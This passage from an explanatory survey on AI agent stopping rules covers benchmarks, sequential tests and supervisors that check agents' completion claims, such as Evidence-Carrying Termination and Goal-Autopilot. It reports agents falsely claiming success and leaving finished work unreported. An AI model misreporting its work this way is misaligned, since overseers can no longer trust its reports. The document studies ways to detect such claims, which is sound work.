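An agent can also check the right thing too weakly to show that it works. DeployBench's hidden test has two layers. The first searches the logs for general faults such as crashes, missing packages and failed compilation. The second looks for the output that the experiment should produce. Of the 181 failed runs, 99 passed the first layer and failed only the second, so a supervisor that looked only for errors would have accepted all 99. The researchers do not report how many agents tested the wrong target and how many tested the right one too weakly. The two categories overlap, because a test of one component is also a weak test of the whole.

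*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) deliberately gives agents visible tests that check much less than the task requires. In each of its 46 tasks, the agent must repair a broken project or complete a long piece of technical work, such as reproducing a published experiment. The visible tests cover file formats, basic commands and a few simple examples. Most of the marks depend on hidden cases with harder inputs, such as renamed fields, missing values or rotated images. An agent that stops as soon as the visible tests pass therefore has evidence for only a small part of what the task demands.

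Each task has several subtasks scored from 0 to 1, and the task's score is their weighted average, so a run can earn partial credit. Across 17 models and 782 runs, only 50 runs reached 0.95, the passing score. Another 90 scored between 0.75 and 0.95. A pass-or-fail grade would group those 90 with the 241 runs that achieved almost nothing.

Li and colleagues name premature stopping, weak self-checking and running out of time among the reasons for failure. The average run lasted 88.9 minutes under a 90-minute limit, so many agents may still have been working when the harness cut them off, and the 90 near-misses are not a count of early exits. The tasks were also deliberately hard. The researchers ran one model repeatedly and adjusted the difficulty until the tasks were challenging but still possible, so agents doing routine work should fail less often.

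### Finished work that goes unreported

Some agents keep acting after they reach the goal. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B brought the house into the required state about equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of runs. But Doubao both reached the goal and reported it in 37.1% of runs, and InternVL in only 17.4%. In 201 of the 399 runs in which InternVL reached the goal, it used up its steps without reporting. After reaching the goal, it mostly kept moving around the house.

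Slowness does not explain this, because agents that reported correctly did so on average 0.9 to 1.9 steps after first reaching the goal, depending on the model. Some failures also come from the answer's format rather than the agent's judgment. A smaller model, RoboBrain2.5-4B, ended 94.4% of the observation tasks with the object's state in view but scored zero on all of them, because it answered "success" or "fail" where the task required "on", "off", "open" or "closed".

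The researchers also tested whether agents would finish better if they had less trouble moving around. After each action, they told the agent whether its path was blocked and whether it was too far away to touch the object. These signals don't indicate whether the task is complete. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the goal 13.9 percentage points more often and reported nearly all of the extra successes. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of false reports fell by 23 points, but its rate of correct endings rose by only 0.9 points. It ran out of steps without reporting more often, and its runs became longer.

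The same thing happens on a smaller scale in DeployBench, where 15 of the 94 runs cut off by time or step limits had already produced a machine that passed the hidden test. Those agents may have been right to continue, since they could not see the test and may have been checking their work. But unlike an agent that keeps trying when it is blocked, they had already completed the task, and a harness that treats every exhausted budget as a failure would discard their work.

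A stopping supervisor that runs only when the agent proposes to stop would never run in these cases. The harness would also have to call it, for example, when the budget runs out or after any action that could have completed the task. In the disputed charge example, the supervisor could check the contract as soon as the refund tool returns success, without waiting for the agent to write its closing message.

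## Deciding how much evidence is enough

Few checks can rule out every way the claims an agent makes when it ends its task could be false. When some doubt is unavoidable, somebody has to decide how much to accept.

The builder should decide how much evidence is enough before the run starts, because anyone who sets the standard after seeing the results can usually find one that the results meet. The task contract is a natural place to write the standard down. Retries also make a wrong pass more likely. Suppose a check wrongly passes unfinished work 20% of the time, and the agent may try again after each failure and stop at the first pass. If the tries are independent, unfinished work passes within five tries 67% of the time.

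### Wald's sequential test

In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald published a rule for decisions of this kind, the sequential probability ratio test. It compares two hypotheses, here that the work is finished and that it is unfinished, and takes observations one at a time. Each observation x gets a score, called its log likelihood ratio:

ln( P(x | finished) / P(x | unfinished) )

The score is positive if the observation is more likely when the work is finished, negative if it is more likely when the work is unfinished, and zero if it is equally likely either way. After each observation, the supervisor adds the score to a running total and compares the total with two thresholds:

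- At ln((1 − β)/α) or above, it accepts the work as finished.
- At ln(β/(1 − α)) or below, it rejects the work as unfinished.
- Anywhere in between, it asks for another observation.

Here α is the chance of accepting unfinished work and β is the chance of rejecting finished work. Both are judged against the true state of the work, whereas a supervisor's false accepts, as defined earlier, are judged against what the run record supports. A supervisor that applies Wald's test perfectly will still approve some unfinished work, at a rate the builder chose.

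With α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, the upper threshold is ln(0.90/0.05), about 2.89, and the lower one is ln(0.10/0.95), about −2.25. If each check passes 80% of the time on finished work and 20% of the time on unfinished work, a pass adds ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39, to the total, and a failure subtracts the same amount. Two straight passes give 2.77, just below the upper threshold, and a third brings the total to 4.16, so the supervisor accepts. Two straight failures give −2.77, so it rejects. Because a failure cancels a pass, the supervisor accepts when passes lead by three and rejects when failures lead by two.

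In this example the actual error rates are lower than the targets, because the total jumps past the thresholds instead of landing exactly on them. The supervisor accepts about 1.5% of unfinished work and rejects about 6.2% of finished work. It needs 4.5 checks on average when the work is finished and 3.2 when it is not. A plan with a fixed number of checks would need six to meet both targets.

The test requires the pass rates for both finished and unfinished work, and builders often know only the first. If a test suite passes 80% of finished work and also 80% of unfinished work, each pass scores ln(0.8/0.8), which is zero, so it provides no evidence that the work is finished. The builder has to measure both rates on work already known to be finished or unfinished.

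The share of accepted work that turns out to be unfinished differs from α because it also depends on how often agents propose to stop too early. Suppose 85 of every 100 proposed endings are unfinished, roughly the rate among GPT-5.4-Mini's reports of SUCCESS in DeployBench. At the target error rates, the supervisor accepts about four of those 85 and about 14 of the 15 finished ones, so nearly a quarter of what it accepts is unfinished. If only 15 of every 100 proposed endings are unfinished, that share is about 1%.

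### Why repeating a check adds little

Scores can be added this way only if the observations are independent given the true state, meaning that once you know whether the work is finished, one result doesn't help you predict the next.

A fixed check, which is ordinary code that gives the same result on the same input, breaks this condition completely. Once it has passed, a second pass is certain whether or not the work is finished. The second pass therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, its score is zero, and the total stays at 1.39 however many times the agent runs the check. A supervisor that counted three passes separately would reach 4.16 and accept 20% of unfinished work, four times the rate the builder chose.

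Different checks can overlap too. Suppose the same person wrote two tests and overlooked the same problem in both. Among work that passes the first test, the second test passes 80% of finished work and 60% of unfinished work. Passing the second test then adds ln(0.8/0.6), or about 0.29, to the log-odds that the work is finished, roughly a fifth of what passing the first test added.

In the disputed-charge case, an agent that checks an entry's status with the processor three times in a minute gains little evidence from the repeats, because it reads the same record each time. Checking again two days later can add evidence, because the entry may have settled or lapsed. The bank's own record is a better second source, unless the bank copies it from the processor.

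*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026), a proposed format for recording the reasons behind an agent's decisions, applies the same argument to panels of language models. Models from the same developer, or trained on overlapping text, tend to make the same mistakes. *TRACE* therefore gives agreement among such models little weight unless their discussion has also produced new evidence that somebody has checked.

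### What errors and further checks cost

The builder chooses α and β based on how much harm each error would do. If accepting unfinished work would be very harmful, the builder might lower α to 0.01. With β still at 0.10, the upper threshold rises to 4.50 and the supervisor needs four straight passes instead of three. Two straight failures are still enough to reject.

Another observation also costs money, and the dispute shows how to include that cost in the calculation. Suppose the evidence so far makes it 80% likely that the second $40 entry is a hold. If the agent closes the case and the entry is really a charge, the customer loses $40, so closing has an expected cost of $8. Handing the case to staff costs $5 either way. If no more evidence is available, the agent should hand the case over. Closing it would be cheaper only if the chance of a hold were above 87.5%.

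Now suppose the agent can make one more independent look-up, which returns "hold" for 80% of holds and 20% of charges. If the result is "hold", the chance of a hold rises to 94%, and closing the case has an expected cost of $2.35. If the result is "charge", the chance of a hold falls to 50%, and the case goes to staff for $5. The expected cost averaged over both results is $3.20, which is $1.80 less than sending the case to staff without the look-up. The agent should therefore make the look-up if it costs less than $1.80.

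This calculation counts the customer's $40 as a cost. A shop that counted only its own expenses would close every such case immediately. The calculation also penalizes giving up, so an agent cannot do well by handing over every case it receives.

### When deferring is the right result

Deferring means leaving the claim undecided, by abstaining or escalating. This is right when the total lies between the thresholds and the next observation would use more resources than it would save, or when no useful observation is left. Wald's test doesn't include this outcome because it assumes another observation is always available.

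Under the TRACE schema, a system must write a record before making any lasting change, such as saving a memory or approving a plan. The record contains the claim, the evidence for it, what is missing, and a verdict (accept, qualify, revise, defer or reject). It also includes the version of the policy that set the thresholds, so a reviewer can see whether the standard changed between two runs. If the verdict is to defer, the record must include which evidence would do most to settle the question.

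Chang and Chang illustrate this with a flood rescue whose events and numbers are invented. A planner wants to send a boat through a channel, and a forecasting model gives the plan a success value of 0.92. But the conditions are unlike those the model can forecast reliably, and its support score is only 0.28. The record therefore defers the decision until there is a current view of the channel. A drone finds debris there, a second record rules out the route, and the boat goes another way. A system that acted on the 0.92 alone would have sent the boat into the debris. Chang and Chang have not tested whether the schema improves decisions.

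TRACE links its stopping rules to a theorem that Wald's test needs the fewest observations on average among all tests with the same error rates. The paper states that this assumes a claim that is either true or false and evidence that arrives in conditionally independent pieces. The theorem's standard form also requires every observation to have the same pair of probabilities, whereas an agent mixes strong checks with weak ones. The dispute alone has four possible states rather than two, and several look-ups may read the same database, so their results may not be independent. The theorem supports the general idea of collecting evidence up to a threshold set in advance, but it does not show that TRACE's stopping conditions are optimal for a real agent.

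When the probabilities are unknown, as they often are, a supervisor can check whether any rival explanation remains untested. Marozzo and Liò (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Investigator*, describe an agent that diagnoses faults in pumps, wiring and machinery by questioning the user. Two parts of the system each propose a cause. If they agree, the agent still looks for a specific rival cause that no informative answer has yet challenged, and asks a question that could distinguish it from the proposed one. The agent keeps a weight for each candidate cause, but it doesn't stop when a weight passes a threshold, because the weights are not calibrated probabilities. It also stops when it has used all 20 permitted questions or has no useful one left.

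On 100 cases from technical forums, the agent scored 79.2 out of 100 for its diagnoses, compared with 72.8 for a simpler agent that also asked questions. The confidence intervals overlap, and the same model played the investigator, the user and the grader. The score fell to 74.0 without the part that challenges the leading explanation, but only to 78.5 when the agent stopped updating the weights. Marozzo and Liò did not test the stopping rule on its own, but these results suggest that looking for evidence against the leading explanation helped more than updating the weights.

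### Turn limits and drafts that stop changing

Many systems use much simpler rules. A turn limit, as in the login repair, ignores the evidence entirely.

Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, tested a stopping rule that does depend on the content. One model uses supplied passages to draft an answer to a question, a second criticises the draft, and the first revises it, for up to six rounds. Software converts each draft into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures the distance between successive drafts as one minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. The loop ends when this distance is below 0.06 twice in a row.

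The table compares several stopping rules with running all six rounds, using 60 test questions. A language model scored the quality of the final answers from 0 to 1, and the six-round answers averaged 0.670.

| Rule | Average rounds | Change in tokens | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop when drafts no longer change | 3.92 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Same rule, also consulting a quality judge every round | 2.40 | +129% | −0.004 |
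| Always stop after three rounds | 3 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Keep the first draft | 1 | −86% | +0.030 |

The rule saved tokens without a detectable loss of quality, but the scores were too noisy to rule out a loss of more than 0.02. A plain limit of three rounds saved more tokens and scored about the same. The first draft scored best, perhaps because the questions had short answers that needed little revision, so longer tasks might give a different ranking. Letting the critic end the loop saved no tokens because it never approved a draft early. Choosing the highest-scoring draft for each question in hindsight would have raised quality by 0.115, but part of that gain is probably not real, since the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

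These results concern the effort that further revision takes. An unchanged draft is still not evidence that the answer is true, because a model that receives no new information will tend to repeat its answer whether it is right or wrong. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1 and the score close to zero. In the dispute, the agent could write "the second entry is a hold" four times, in increasingly similar words, without ever asking the processor. Wang and colleagues' models repeated their false reports of completion just as consistently. When its drafts converge, the agent has a reason to stop rewriting, but it then needs either a new observation or a weaker claim.

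### Training an agent to recognise when it has enough

The agent already reads every result, so the cheapest arrangement would be for it to apply the threshold itself. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *CaRT*, trained small models to decide when a medical interview had gathered enough information for a diagnosis. They built the training examples in pairs:

1. They simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient. After each answer, a separate model attempted the diagnosis 50 times, which gave a success rate for the conversation up to that point.
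2. They looked for a single answer that raised the success rate by at least 50 percentage points. The conversation up to and including that answer became an example of when to stop.
3. They replaced the last question with a different one, chosen so that the success rate was below 30%. This version became an example of when to continue.
4. GPT-4o wrote a reason for each decision, and the model learned to give a reason before deciding.

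The two conversations in a pair differ only in the last exchange, so the model cannot tell them apart by counting questions. In three conversations that the researchers examined, a model trained on randomly chosen examples instead of pairs stopped more often as the conversation grew longer, whatever the patient had said. Models trained on pairs stopped more often at the points where the success rate jumped. They also beat a rule that always asked a fixed number of questions. On skin diseases, which the training had not covered, their advantage over this rule was smaller, but the model trained on random examples did worse than the rule.

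In a direct test, Liu and colleagues showed models 51 new pairs and asked whether each conversation contained enough information. The untrained model was right 56.7% of the time, the fully trained one 66.3%, and a version trained on pairs without the written reasons 84.9%. The researchers suspect that this last version was fitted too closely to familiar kinds of conversation, based on a further test on about 30 conversations with wide margins of error.

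The models had at most three billion parameters, and a separate model generated the questions, so the study does not show that an agent can learn to investigate and to stop at the same time. The standard is also much more lenient than a builder who chooses α = 0.05 would want, since a conversation could count as complete when the diagnosis was right only half the time. Making the standard stricter requires building new examples and retraining, because it is part of the training data.

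### Telling an agent the rule and enforcing it

A builder who cannot retrain the model can write the rule into its instructions or have the harness apply it. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two. Seven agents answered questions with a search tool that the researchers could make fail by having it return irrelevant paragraphs. In some runs the tool failed throughout, and in others it recovered after one to three failures, so an agent that gave up immediately would also do badly. Each run allowed eight actions.

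The agents whose judgments the researchers recorded called the failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time, but most kept searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered in at most 7% of cases.

Under the rule, the agent had to answer after judging five consecutive results useless. The prompt stated this rule in one condition, and in another the harness enforced it by removing every action except answering. A third condition instead stated the budget, with a count of the actions left and a warning that unanswered questions counted as wrong. The table shows the share of questions that four of the agents answered correctly, averaged over five patterns of failure and one pattern without failures.

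| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 19.2% | 26.3% | 44.8% | 50.9% |
| Rule stated in the prompt | 20.6% | 26.7% | 43.9% | 52.6% |
| Rule enforced by the harness | 23.7% | 32.8% | 47.4% | 57.2% |
| Budget stated in the prompt | 32.8% | 31.2% | 46.4% | 58.1% |
| Budget stated and rule enforced | 37.5% | 33.7% | 47.8% | 57.8% |

Stating the rule barely changed the results, while enforcing it improved them for all four models. Stating the budget often worked as well or better, so success rates alone are not enough to tell what made an agent stop. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared two groups of runs at the same step. In the first, the agent had judged every result so far useless. In the second, it had judged an earlier result useful but the latest one useless. An agent that counts consecutive useless results should stop more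 often in the first group. Under the enforced rule, agents stopped more often in the first group by 33 to 37 percentage points, as the design guarantees. When the rule was only stated, two models stopped more often in the first group, by 8 or 9 points, and the other two stopped more often in the second. Showing the three smaller models a running count of the results they had judged useless did not help either.

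Doubling the budget to 16 actions led the three smaller models that knew their budget to answer at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth. On a failing source, they made about twice as many tool calls and gained nothing. Under the enforced rule, the typical stopping point did not change, although a prespecified test of this failed for Qwen2.5-7B.

Larger models did somewhat better without help. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose own decisions to stop depended partly on the evidence, yet it still used up its budget on 45% of the questions where the enforced rule would have stopped it. Enforcement raised its overall success from 63.2% to 65.3% on 100 questions, but that gain is too small to distinguish from chance. The study did not include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

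The enforced rule has a serious flaw for a stopping supervisor, because it ends the search by forcing a guess. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached five useless results in a row on 284 questions. When made to answer at that point, it was right on 114 of them (40%). If the search has failed from the start, even a right answer comes from the model's memory and has no support in the run record. A harness that requires justified endings could use the same count to make the agent report that the search had failed, or to send it to another source. Zhang and colleagues tried something close to the second option. They added a slower backup search and disabled the failing tool after five useless results, which made two models' decisions to leave that tool depend on the evidence.

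The choice of five also depends on the tool. The researchers chose it using 100 separate questions, with sources that recovered after at most three failures. If a source takes longer to recover, the rule can end the search just before it does, so a builder would have to choose the number again for each real tool. Judging the results may not require a language model. In an exploratory comparison, a simple program that labeled a result useless when it shared few words with the question did about as well as the agents' own judgments.

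## Checking the evidence with fixed rules

A harness can also apply fixed rules when an agent proposes to end its task. In Liu's supervisor, Evidence-Carrying Termination, the agent fills in a form that states what it has established and where the evidence is, and ordinary code compares each entry with the stored tool results. No language model takes part in the verdict, so persuasive wording can't affect it.

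### The contract, the ledger and the certificate

The supervisor reads three documents, and the agent writes only one of them, the certificate.

The task contract lists the slots that the answer must fill. A slot is one named part of the answer, such as the status of a card entry. For each slot, the contract specifies which item and dates the evidence must concern, how many tool results the agent must cite, which calculations it may use, whether the value may be empty, and how much rounding error is allowed.

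The evidence ledger holds a receipt for each tool call. A program called an adapter writes the receipts from the run record. Each receipt identifies the task, the tool and the call, and gives the item and period the result covers. It also records whether the call succeeded and whether its result passed validation. Finally, it contains digests of the arguments, response and value. A digest is a short fingerprint computed from data, and it changes if the data change.

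For every claim in the certificate, the agent gives the slot, the value, the receipts that support the value, and the calculation that derives it from them. The agent picks the calculation from a closed list, with options such as copying, adding, subtracting, sorting, and taking the largest few, and cannot submit its own code. One option is for abstentions and applies only when all the cited values are empty, so the agent can certify that data are missing only if it looked for them.

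*Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) describes SpecHarness, a system with a similar division of powers. The agent may plan, write code and propose repairs, but it cannot edit the ledger, enter a test result, mark a requirement as met or authorize the end of the run.

### The order of the checks

When the agent submits a certificate, Liu's code runs these checks:

1. Binding: the certificate must carry the digests of this task's description and of this ledger. An agent cannot reuse a certificate from another task or from an earlier state of the record.
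2. Coverage: every required slot must be present, with no duplicates and no extra slots that the contract forbids.
3. Validity: each cited receipt must exist, and must record a call that succeeded and a result that passed validation. A call can appear to succeed and still return an error message inside the response.
4. Scope: the number of receipts must be right, and they must concern the right item, attribute, level of detail and dates.
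5. Permitted calculation: the contract must allow the calculation, with exactly the settings that the agent used.
6. Replay: the code repeats the calculation on the stored values and must get the agent's value, within the permitted rounding error.

Checks 3 to 6 run on each claim in turn. Any failure returns "continue" with a code for the reason. A certificate has to pass every check, so the order doesn't change which certificates succeed, but it determines which reason code the agent receives.

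Because no model is involved, an auditor can repeat the decision months later. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026) describes another system where the model proposes evidence and the harness grades it. It proves that the system's certificates are repeatable too, and reports that shuffling the evidence never changed the verdict.

### A certificate for the disputed charge

Suppose the shop writes a contract for finding out whether it overcharged a customer, leaving the refund aside. The contract requires the processor's status for each of the two entries and the amount of any overcharge. The agent makes three look-ups, and the ledger then contains:

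- R1: the order, with a price of $40
- R2: the processor's report on entry A, settled, $40
- R3: the processor's report on entry B, settled, $40

The agent submits this certificate, along with the digests of the task description and the ledger:

| Slot | Value | Receipts | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of entry A | Settled | R2 | Copy |
| Status of entry B | Settled | R3 | Copy |
| Amount overcharged | $40 | R1, R2, R3 | Settled amounts minus the order's price |

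The code copies both statuses, adds $40 and $40, subtracts the price, and gets the agent's $40. It returns "complete".

Suppose R3 shows "hold, $40" and the agent still reports entry B as settled. The digests match, every slot is present, R3 is a valid receipt about entry B, and copying is a permitted calculation. But copying the status from R3 gives "hold" where the certificate has "settled", so the supervisor returns "continue" with the code for a failed replay. Only one $40 charge has settled against a price of $40, so the overcharge is $0. The certificate would pass if the agent corrected the status to "hold" and the overcharge to $0.

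If the agent had cited R2 as evidence for entry B, copying would have given "settled" and the replay would have succeeded. The scope check prevents this because R2 concerns entry A.

### What an approval guarantees

Liu calls the guarantee relative soundness. If the contract is complete and the ledger is accurate, an approval means that every required slot has a value, every cited receipt is valid and in scope, and a permitted calculation reproduces each value. The guarantee holds because the code returns "complete" only after all of these checks pass.

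The checks do not establish whether the receipts are true, so a mislabelled hold would pass all of them. The digests are not signatures and do not prove who wrote the ledger, so a malicious adapter could invent a consistent set of receipts.

The guarantee also doesn't cover anything missing from the contract. The shop's contract above, for example, doesn't require both entries to belong to the same order. If the customer had bought two $40 items, both charges would have settled, and the certificate would show an overcharge that never happened. The guarantee doesn't cover free text either. If the agent writes its own message to the customer, the shop needs some way to keep that message consistent with the certificate, such as a template that it fills with the certified values.

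Other designs make the contract stricter in ways the shop could use. *ADF-EA* (2026) accepts old evidence that something happened, but for a claim about the present it requires recent evidence or a sound reason to think that nothing has changed. The shop might therefore accept an old receipt for a settled charge, which usually stays settled, but require a fresh one for a hold, which can become a charge an hour after the look-up. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) labels each required check with the weakest basis that may settle it, either the run record or the state of the world after the run. The shop could accept the record for the status look-ups but query the processor again to confirm that a refund exists.

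### Results on prepared endings

Liu first tested the supervisor on endings he had prepared himself. He generated eight small artificial datasets, each with six tasks: looking up a value, totalling values, listing the largest few, comparing two periods, combining records across a hierarchy, and reporting that data are missing. He included a task only if two independent programs agreed on its answer. He used 12 of the 48 tasks for development and 36 for the test.

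Each test task came with one sound ending and eight faulty ones. In the faulty endings:

- the agent signals completion without making the required claims;
- the evidence concerns a different item;
- a response that looks successful contains an error;
- the item or the dates differ from those the task specifies;
- a required slot is missing;
- the agent retrieved the right value, but the certificate contains a different one;
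- the agent cites a receipt that does not exist;
- the agent keeps repeating a call although it could still recover.

That makes 288 faulty endings and 36 sound ones.

| Method | Faulty endings accepted, of 288 | Sound endings not accepted, of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence-Carrying Termination | 0 | 0 |
| Main comparator, a critic from an existing codebase | 252 | 0 |
| Language model reading the full record | 56 | 18 |
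| Comparison arm given the right answers | 144 | 0 |

Three simpler methods, including trusting the agent's completion signal and asking the agent to check itself, also accepted 252 each.

The gap between 0 and 252 accepted faulty endings overstates the supervisor's advantage. The main comparator has shortcuts in ordinary code that approve an ending without calling its language model, and those shortcuts decided every case in this study. The study therefore compared two sets of fixed rules, one of which is very permissive. The comparator also accepted seven of the eight faulty endings for every task, so the 95% interval around the difference of 87.5 percentage points has zero width. The 288 cases provide far less information than 288 independent trials would.

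The arm with the right answers is more informative. Four of the eight faults spoil the evidence but can leave the answer correct: evidence about a different item, a hidden error, a changed scope and an invented receipt. A supervisor that compares only answers cannot detect these four faults, which across 36 tasks would account for exactly 144 acceptances.

### Which checks did the work

Liu then removed one check at a time and counted how many of the 36 endings with the matching fault the weakened supervisor accepted.

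| Check removed | Matching fault | Newly accepted, of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | A required slot is missing | 36 |
| Replay | A value differs from the one retrieved | 36 |
| Task and scope | The item or dates are wrong | 12 |
| Validity | A response contains a hidden error | 0 |
| References to the ledger | A cited receipt does not exist | 0 |

The coverage and replay checks have no backup. Removing either one let the fault it targets through every time. The other two checks can still be useful, even though removing either let no faults through, because the checks overlap. For example, an invented receipt also leaves the claim without the evidence it needs, so another check can catch it. None of the eight faults corresponded to the rule on permitted calculations, so the experiment doesn't show whether that rule matters. Without a separate check for whether the agent could still recover,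 the system declared all 36 repeating agents stuck, although each could have recovered.

### Results when the agent can keep working

In a second study, an agent had to respond to the supervisor's refusals. Liu generated 24 new tasks and started each from two points, one with all the evidence in place and one with some missing but recoverable. The agent could make up to four decisions and three more tool calls. Each of four methods ran from both starting points with three random seeds, for 576 runs. Two tasks tested faults that made the ledger untrustworthy, and Liu reports them separately, which leaves 528 runs in the main analysis.

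The main comparator this time was the same critic together with its controller, the code around it that allows one attempt at recovery.

| Method | Premature stops, of 66 | Supported completions, of 132 | Refusals with all evidence in place, of 66 | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence-Carrying Termination | 0 | 97 | 0 | 1.99 |
| Critic with its controller | 40 | 92 | 0 | 1.09 |
| Critic alone | 47 | 84 | 0 | 1.02 |
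| Language model reading the full record | 18 | 64 | 21 | 2.34 |

Liu's supervisor and the controller differed by 61 percentage points in premature stops (95% interval 41 to 79) and by 3.8 points in supported completions (95% interval 0 to 9.1). Liu had set out to show only that completions would not fall by more than 10 points, and the result meets that standard without establishing an improvement. The extra turns and tokens added about a quarter of a cent to the cost of each run.

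Most of the premature stops that the supervisor prevented became unfinished tasks. It refused none of the 66 runs that began with all the evidence, so those runs presumably account for 66 of its 97 supported completions. That leaves 31 completions among the 66 runs that began with evidence missing, with the other 35 unfinished. By the same arithmetic, the controller completed 26 of these runs and stopped prematurely in the other 40. The supervisor therefore replaced 40 unsupported endings with about five more completions and 35 unfinished tasks. This is an improvement for a shop that would otherwise tell customers something unfounded, provided that the unfinished tasks can end in some way other than completion.

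### How far to trust these results

Liu designed each fault to break a requirement that the code enforces, so a perfect score shows that the code works as intended but is little evidence of how it handles errors that nobody anticipated. The second study included three new kinds of fault. In 18 runs with these faults, the supervisor allowed no premature stops, compared with six for the controller, but these faults also violated the contract.

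A poorly chosen contract can approve a premature stop. In the DeployBench task described earlier, the agent tested a code library instead of running the paper's experiment. A contract that required "one passing test" would have approved that ending, and checking the receipts would not have caught the mistake. Liu's studies assumed good contracts and did not measure how often people write bad ones.

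The tasks were also artificial, with tools that returned results instantly and consistently, and all the model calls used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. A stronger model might make fewer unsupported claims under any method, which would shrink the supervisor's advantage. In the second study, each method made its own calls to the model, so the methods were not compared on identical proposals. No independent group has reported reproducing the results. Liu released the tasks, the code and a record of every run in the second study, so others can recompute the totals. They cannot rescore the model's original certificates, because he did not keep the text of its proposals.

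The second study still provides evidence, which the prepared endings could not, that the form did not prevent sound endings when the model had to fill in the certificates itself.

### Evidence that makes an explanation likelier

Liu's contract suits tasks in which a tool returns the fact needed for the answer. In fault diagnosis, a result might only make one explanation more likely than another. The controller in *HESP*, which investigates security alerts, therefore keeps a probability for each candidate cause. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, using a table of how often each look-up gives each result under each cause.

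In one example, an alert reports a spike in failed logins and web errors. The controller considers nine possible causes, including "other", and gives each a starting probability of 0.111. It then chooses the look-up with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty relative to its cost.

1. The addresses sending the traffic look normal, which leaves four causes at 0.238 each.
2. The pattern of web requests looks normal too, which leaves three at 0.327.
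3. The configuration shows an administration page open to the public without a password. This cause rises to 0.966.

This meets the acceptance rule because the probability is above 0.8 and a current observation raised it. If the incident changes during the investigation, the controller resets the probabilities, and earlier observations no longer count as current. A failed look-up, such as one made while a server is briefly unavailable, does not count as evidence.

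The controller applies this rule before each of the agent's turns and can end the run without waiting for the agent, so finished work no longer goes unreported. In an earlier study by the same researchers, the small model Llama-3.1-8B requested another look-up in all 3,389 of its decisions, even when the prompt stated that none were left. When the controller could stop the run, the share of cases with a verified cause rose from 0% to 91.7%.

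However, an observation that raises the probability of a cause is only weak support for it. In the example, the normal traffic raised the probability of several causes at once. For each of the five models tested, six of the 72 runs failed because the controller identified the right cause, a hidden communication channel, only by eliminating the alternatives. The verifier that scored the runs required an observation that only this cause produces. Under the definition of evidence as a set of possible states, elimination can justify a claim if the list of causes is complete. *HESP*'s verifier is stricter because the list may be incomplete in practice.

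Two larger models, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, completed every case when they chose when to stop, because they waited for the direct evidence. Waiting raised their look-up cost to 5.5 and 9.0 units per case, compared with 2.3 when the controller could end the run. A builder who wants direct evidence could require it in the acceptance rule, but would then see the same increase.

The method depends on its table of probabilities, which the researchers filled in by counting results in development runs with known causes. When they asked the language models to supply the numbers instead, the share of completed cases fell to between 7% and 38%. The development runs and the tests came from the same simulator, which had only 24 tasks and behaved almost deterministically, so the counts were unusually accurate. A company would have to count from its own resolved cases. Even with a perfect table,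 up to one verdict in five could be wrong at a threshold of 0.8.

### Letting a model write the contract

Both designs require somebody to prepare the standard, either as a contract or as a table. In *Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026), a language model writes the standard at the start of each run. The model turns the goal into a sequence of steps and gives each step a gate, a check that the harness can execute. The harness marks the task DONE only after every gate on the path has run and passed. If a gate keeps failing, the run ends in STALL, which records that the work is unfinished.

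Deng proves that DONE implies the goal holds, under three assumptions:

- When a gate passes, the condition it tests is true.
- No path leads to DONE except through gates that have run and passed.
- The conditions on the path together amount to the goal.

The proof is that if the status is DONE, every gate on the path passed, so every condition is true and the goal holds. This guarantees a correct ending, whereas Liu guarantees only a justified one, but it assumes that gates never pass when their conditions are false. A gate that searches a log for errors breaks that assumption if it also passes when the log is missing.

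The third assumption is the weak one, because a model writes the plan. In a development test, the goal named a file hello.py, but a weak model wrote gates for hellopy.py. Another goal required the program to reject five kinds of unsafe file path, and the model reduced this to a single gate that one line of code could satisfy. The agent passed these gates without cheating and reported success, but its work failed a hidden test. Deng therefore added an audit of the plan before the agent starts. A short script checks, among other things, that every file name in the goal appears in the plan, and then a language model looks for missing requirements.

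The main experiment compared the system with Reflexion, which has an agent criticize its own attempts and retry, and StateFlow, which also moves through fixed stages but doesn't require that gates pass. The 70 tasks consisted of 20 small programming problems and 50 real bug reports from SWE-bench Lite, a set of repairs to open-source software. With three models and five seeds, each system made 1,050 runs.

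| System | Reported success correctly | Reported success falsely | False share of reported successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-Autopilot | 80 | 10 (0.95%) | 11% |
| Reflexion | 92 | 85 (8.10%) | 48% |
| StateFlow | 293 | 263 (25.05%) | 47% |

The figure of 80 follows from the success rates Deng gives for the two sets of tasks. His summary table has 85, but that would make the row add up to 1,055 runs.

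The headline rate of 0.95% is weaker evidence for the gates than it seems, because in 866 of the 1,050 runs the audit rejected the plan before the agent did anything, and a run that ends there cannot report false success. Deng argues that the comparison with StateFlow isolates the effect of the gates, but StateFlow lacks the audit as well as the gates. The last column of the table excludes the refusals by counting only runs that reported success, and Goal-Autopilot still does much better on that measure.

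That advantage comes from the small problems. On the bug reports, Goal-Autopilot completed no tasks in 750 runs, and all five of its reports of success were false. StateFlow falsely reported success in 253 runs on the same tasks. On the small problems, the systems' false success rates were too close to distinguish. All ten of Goal-Autopilot's false successes came from the strongest of the three models, so better models may get more bad work past the gates. The audit also blocks good work. In an earlier pilot, it stopped 7 of 35 runs in which the agent would have produced a working program.

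### Certifying a plan before it runs

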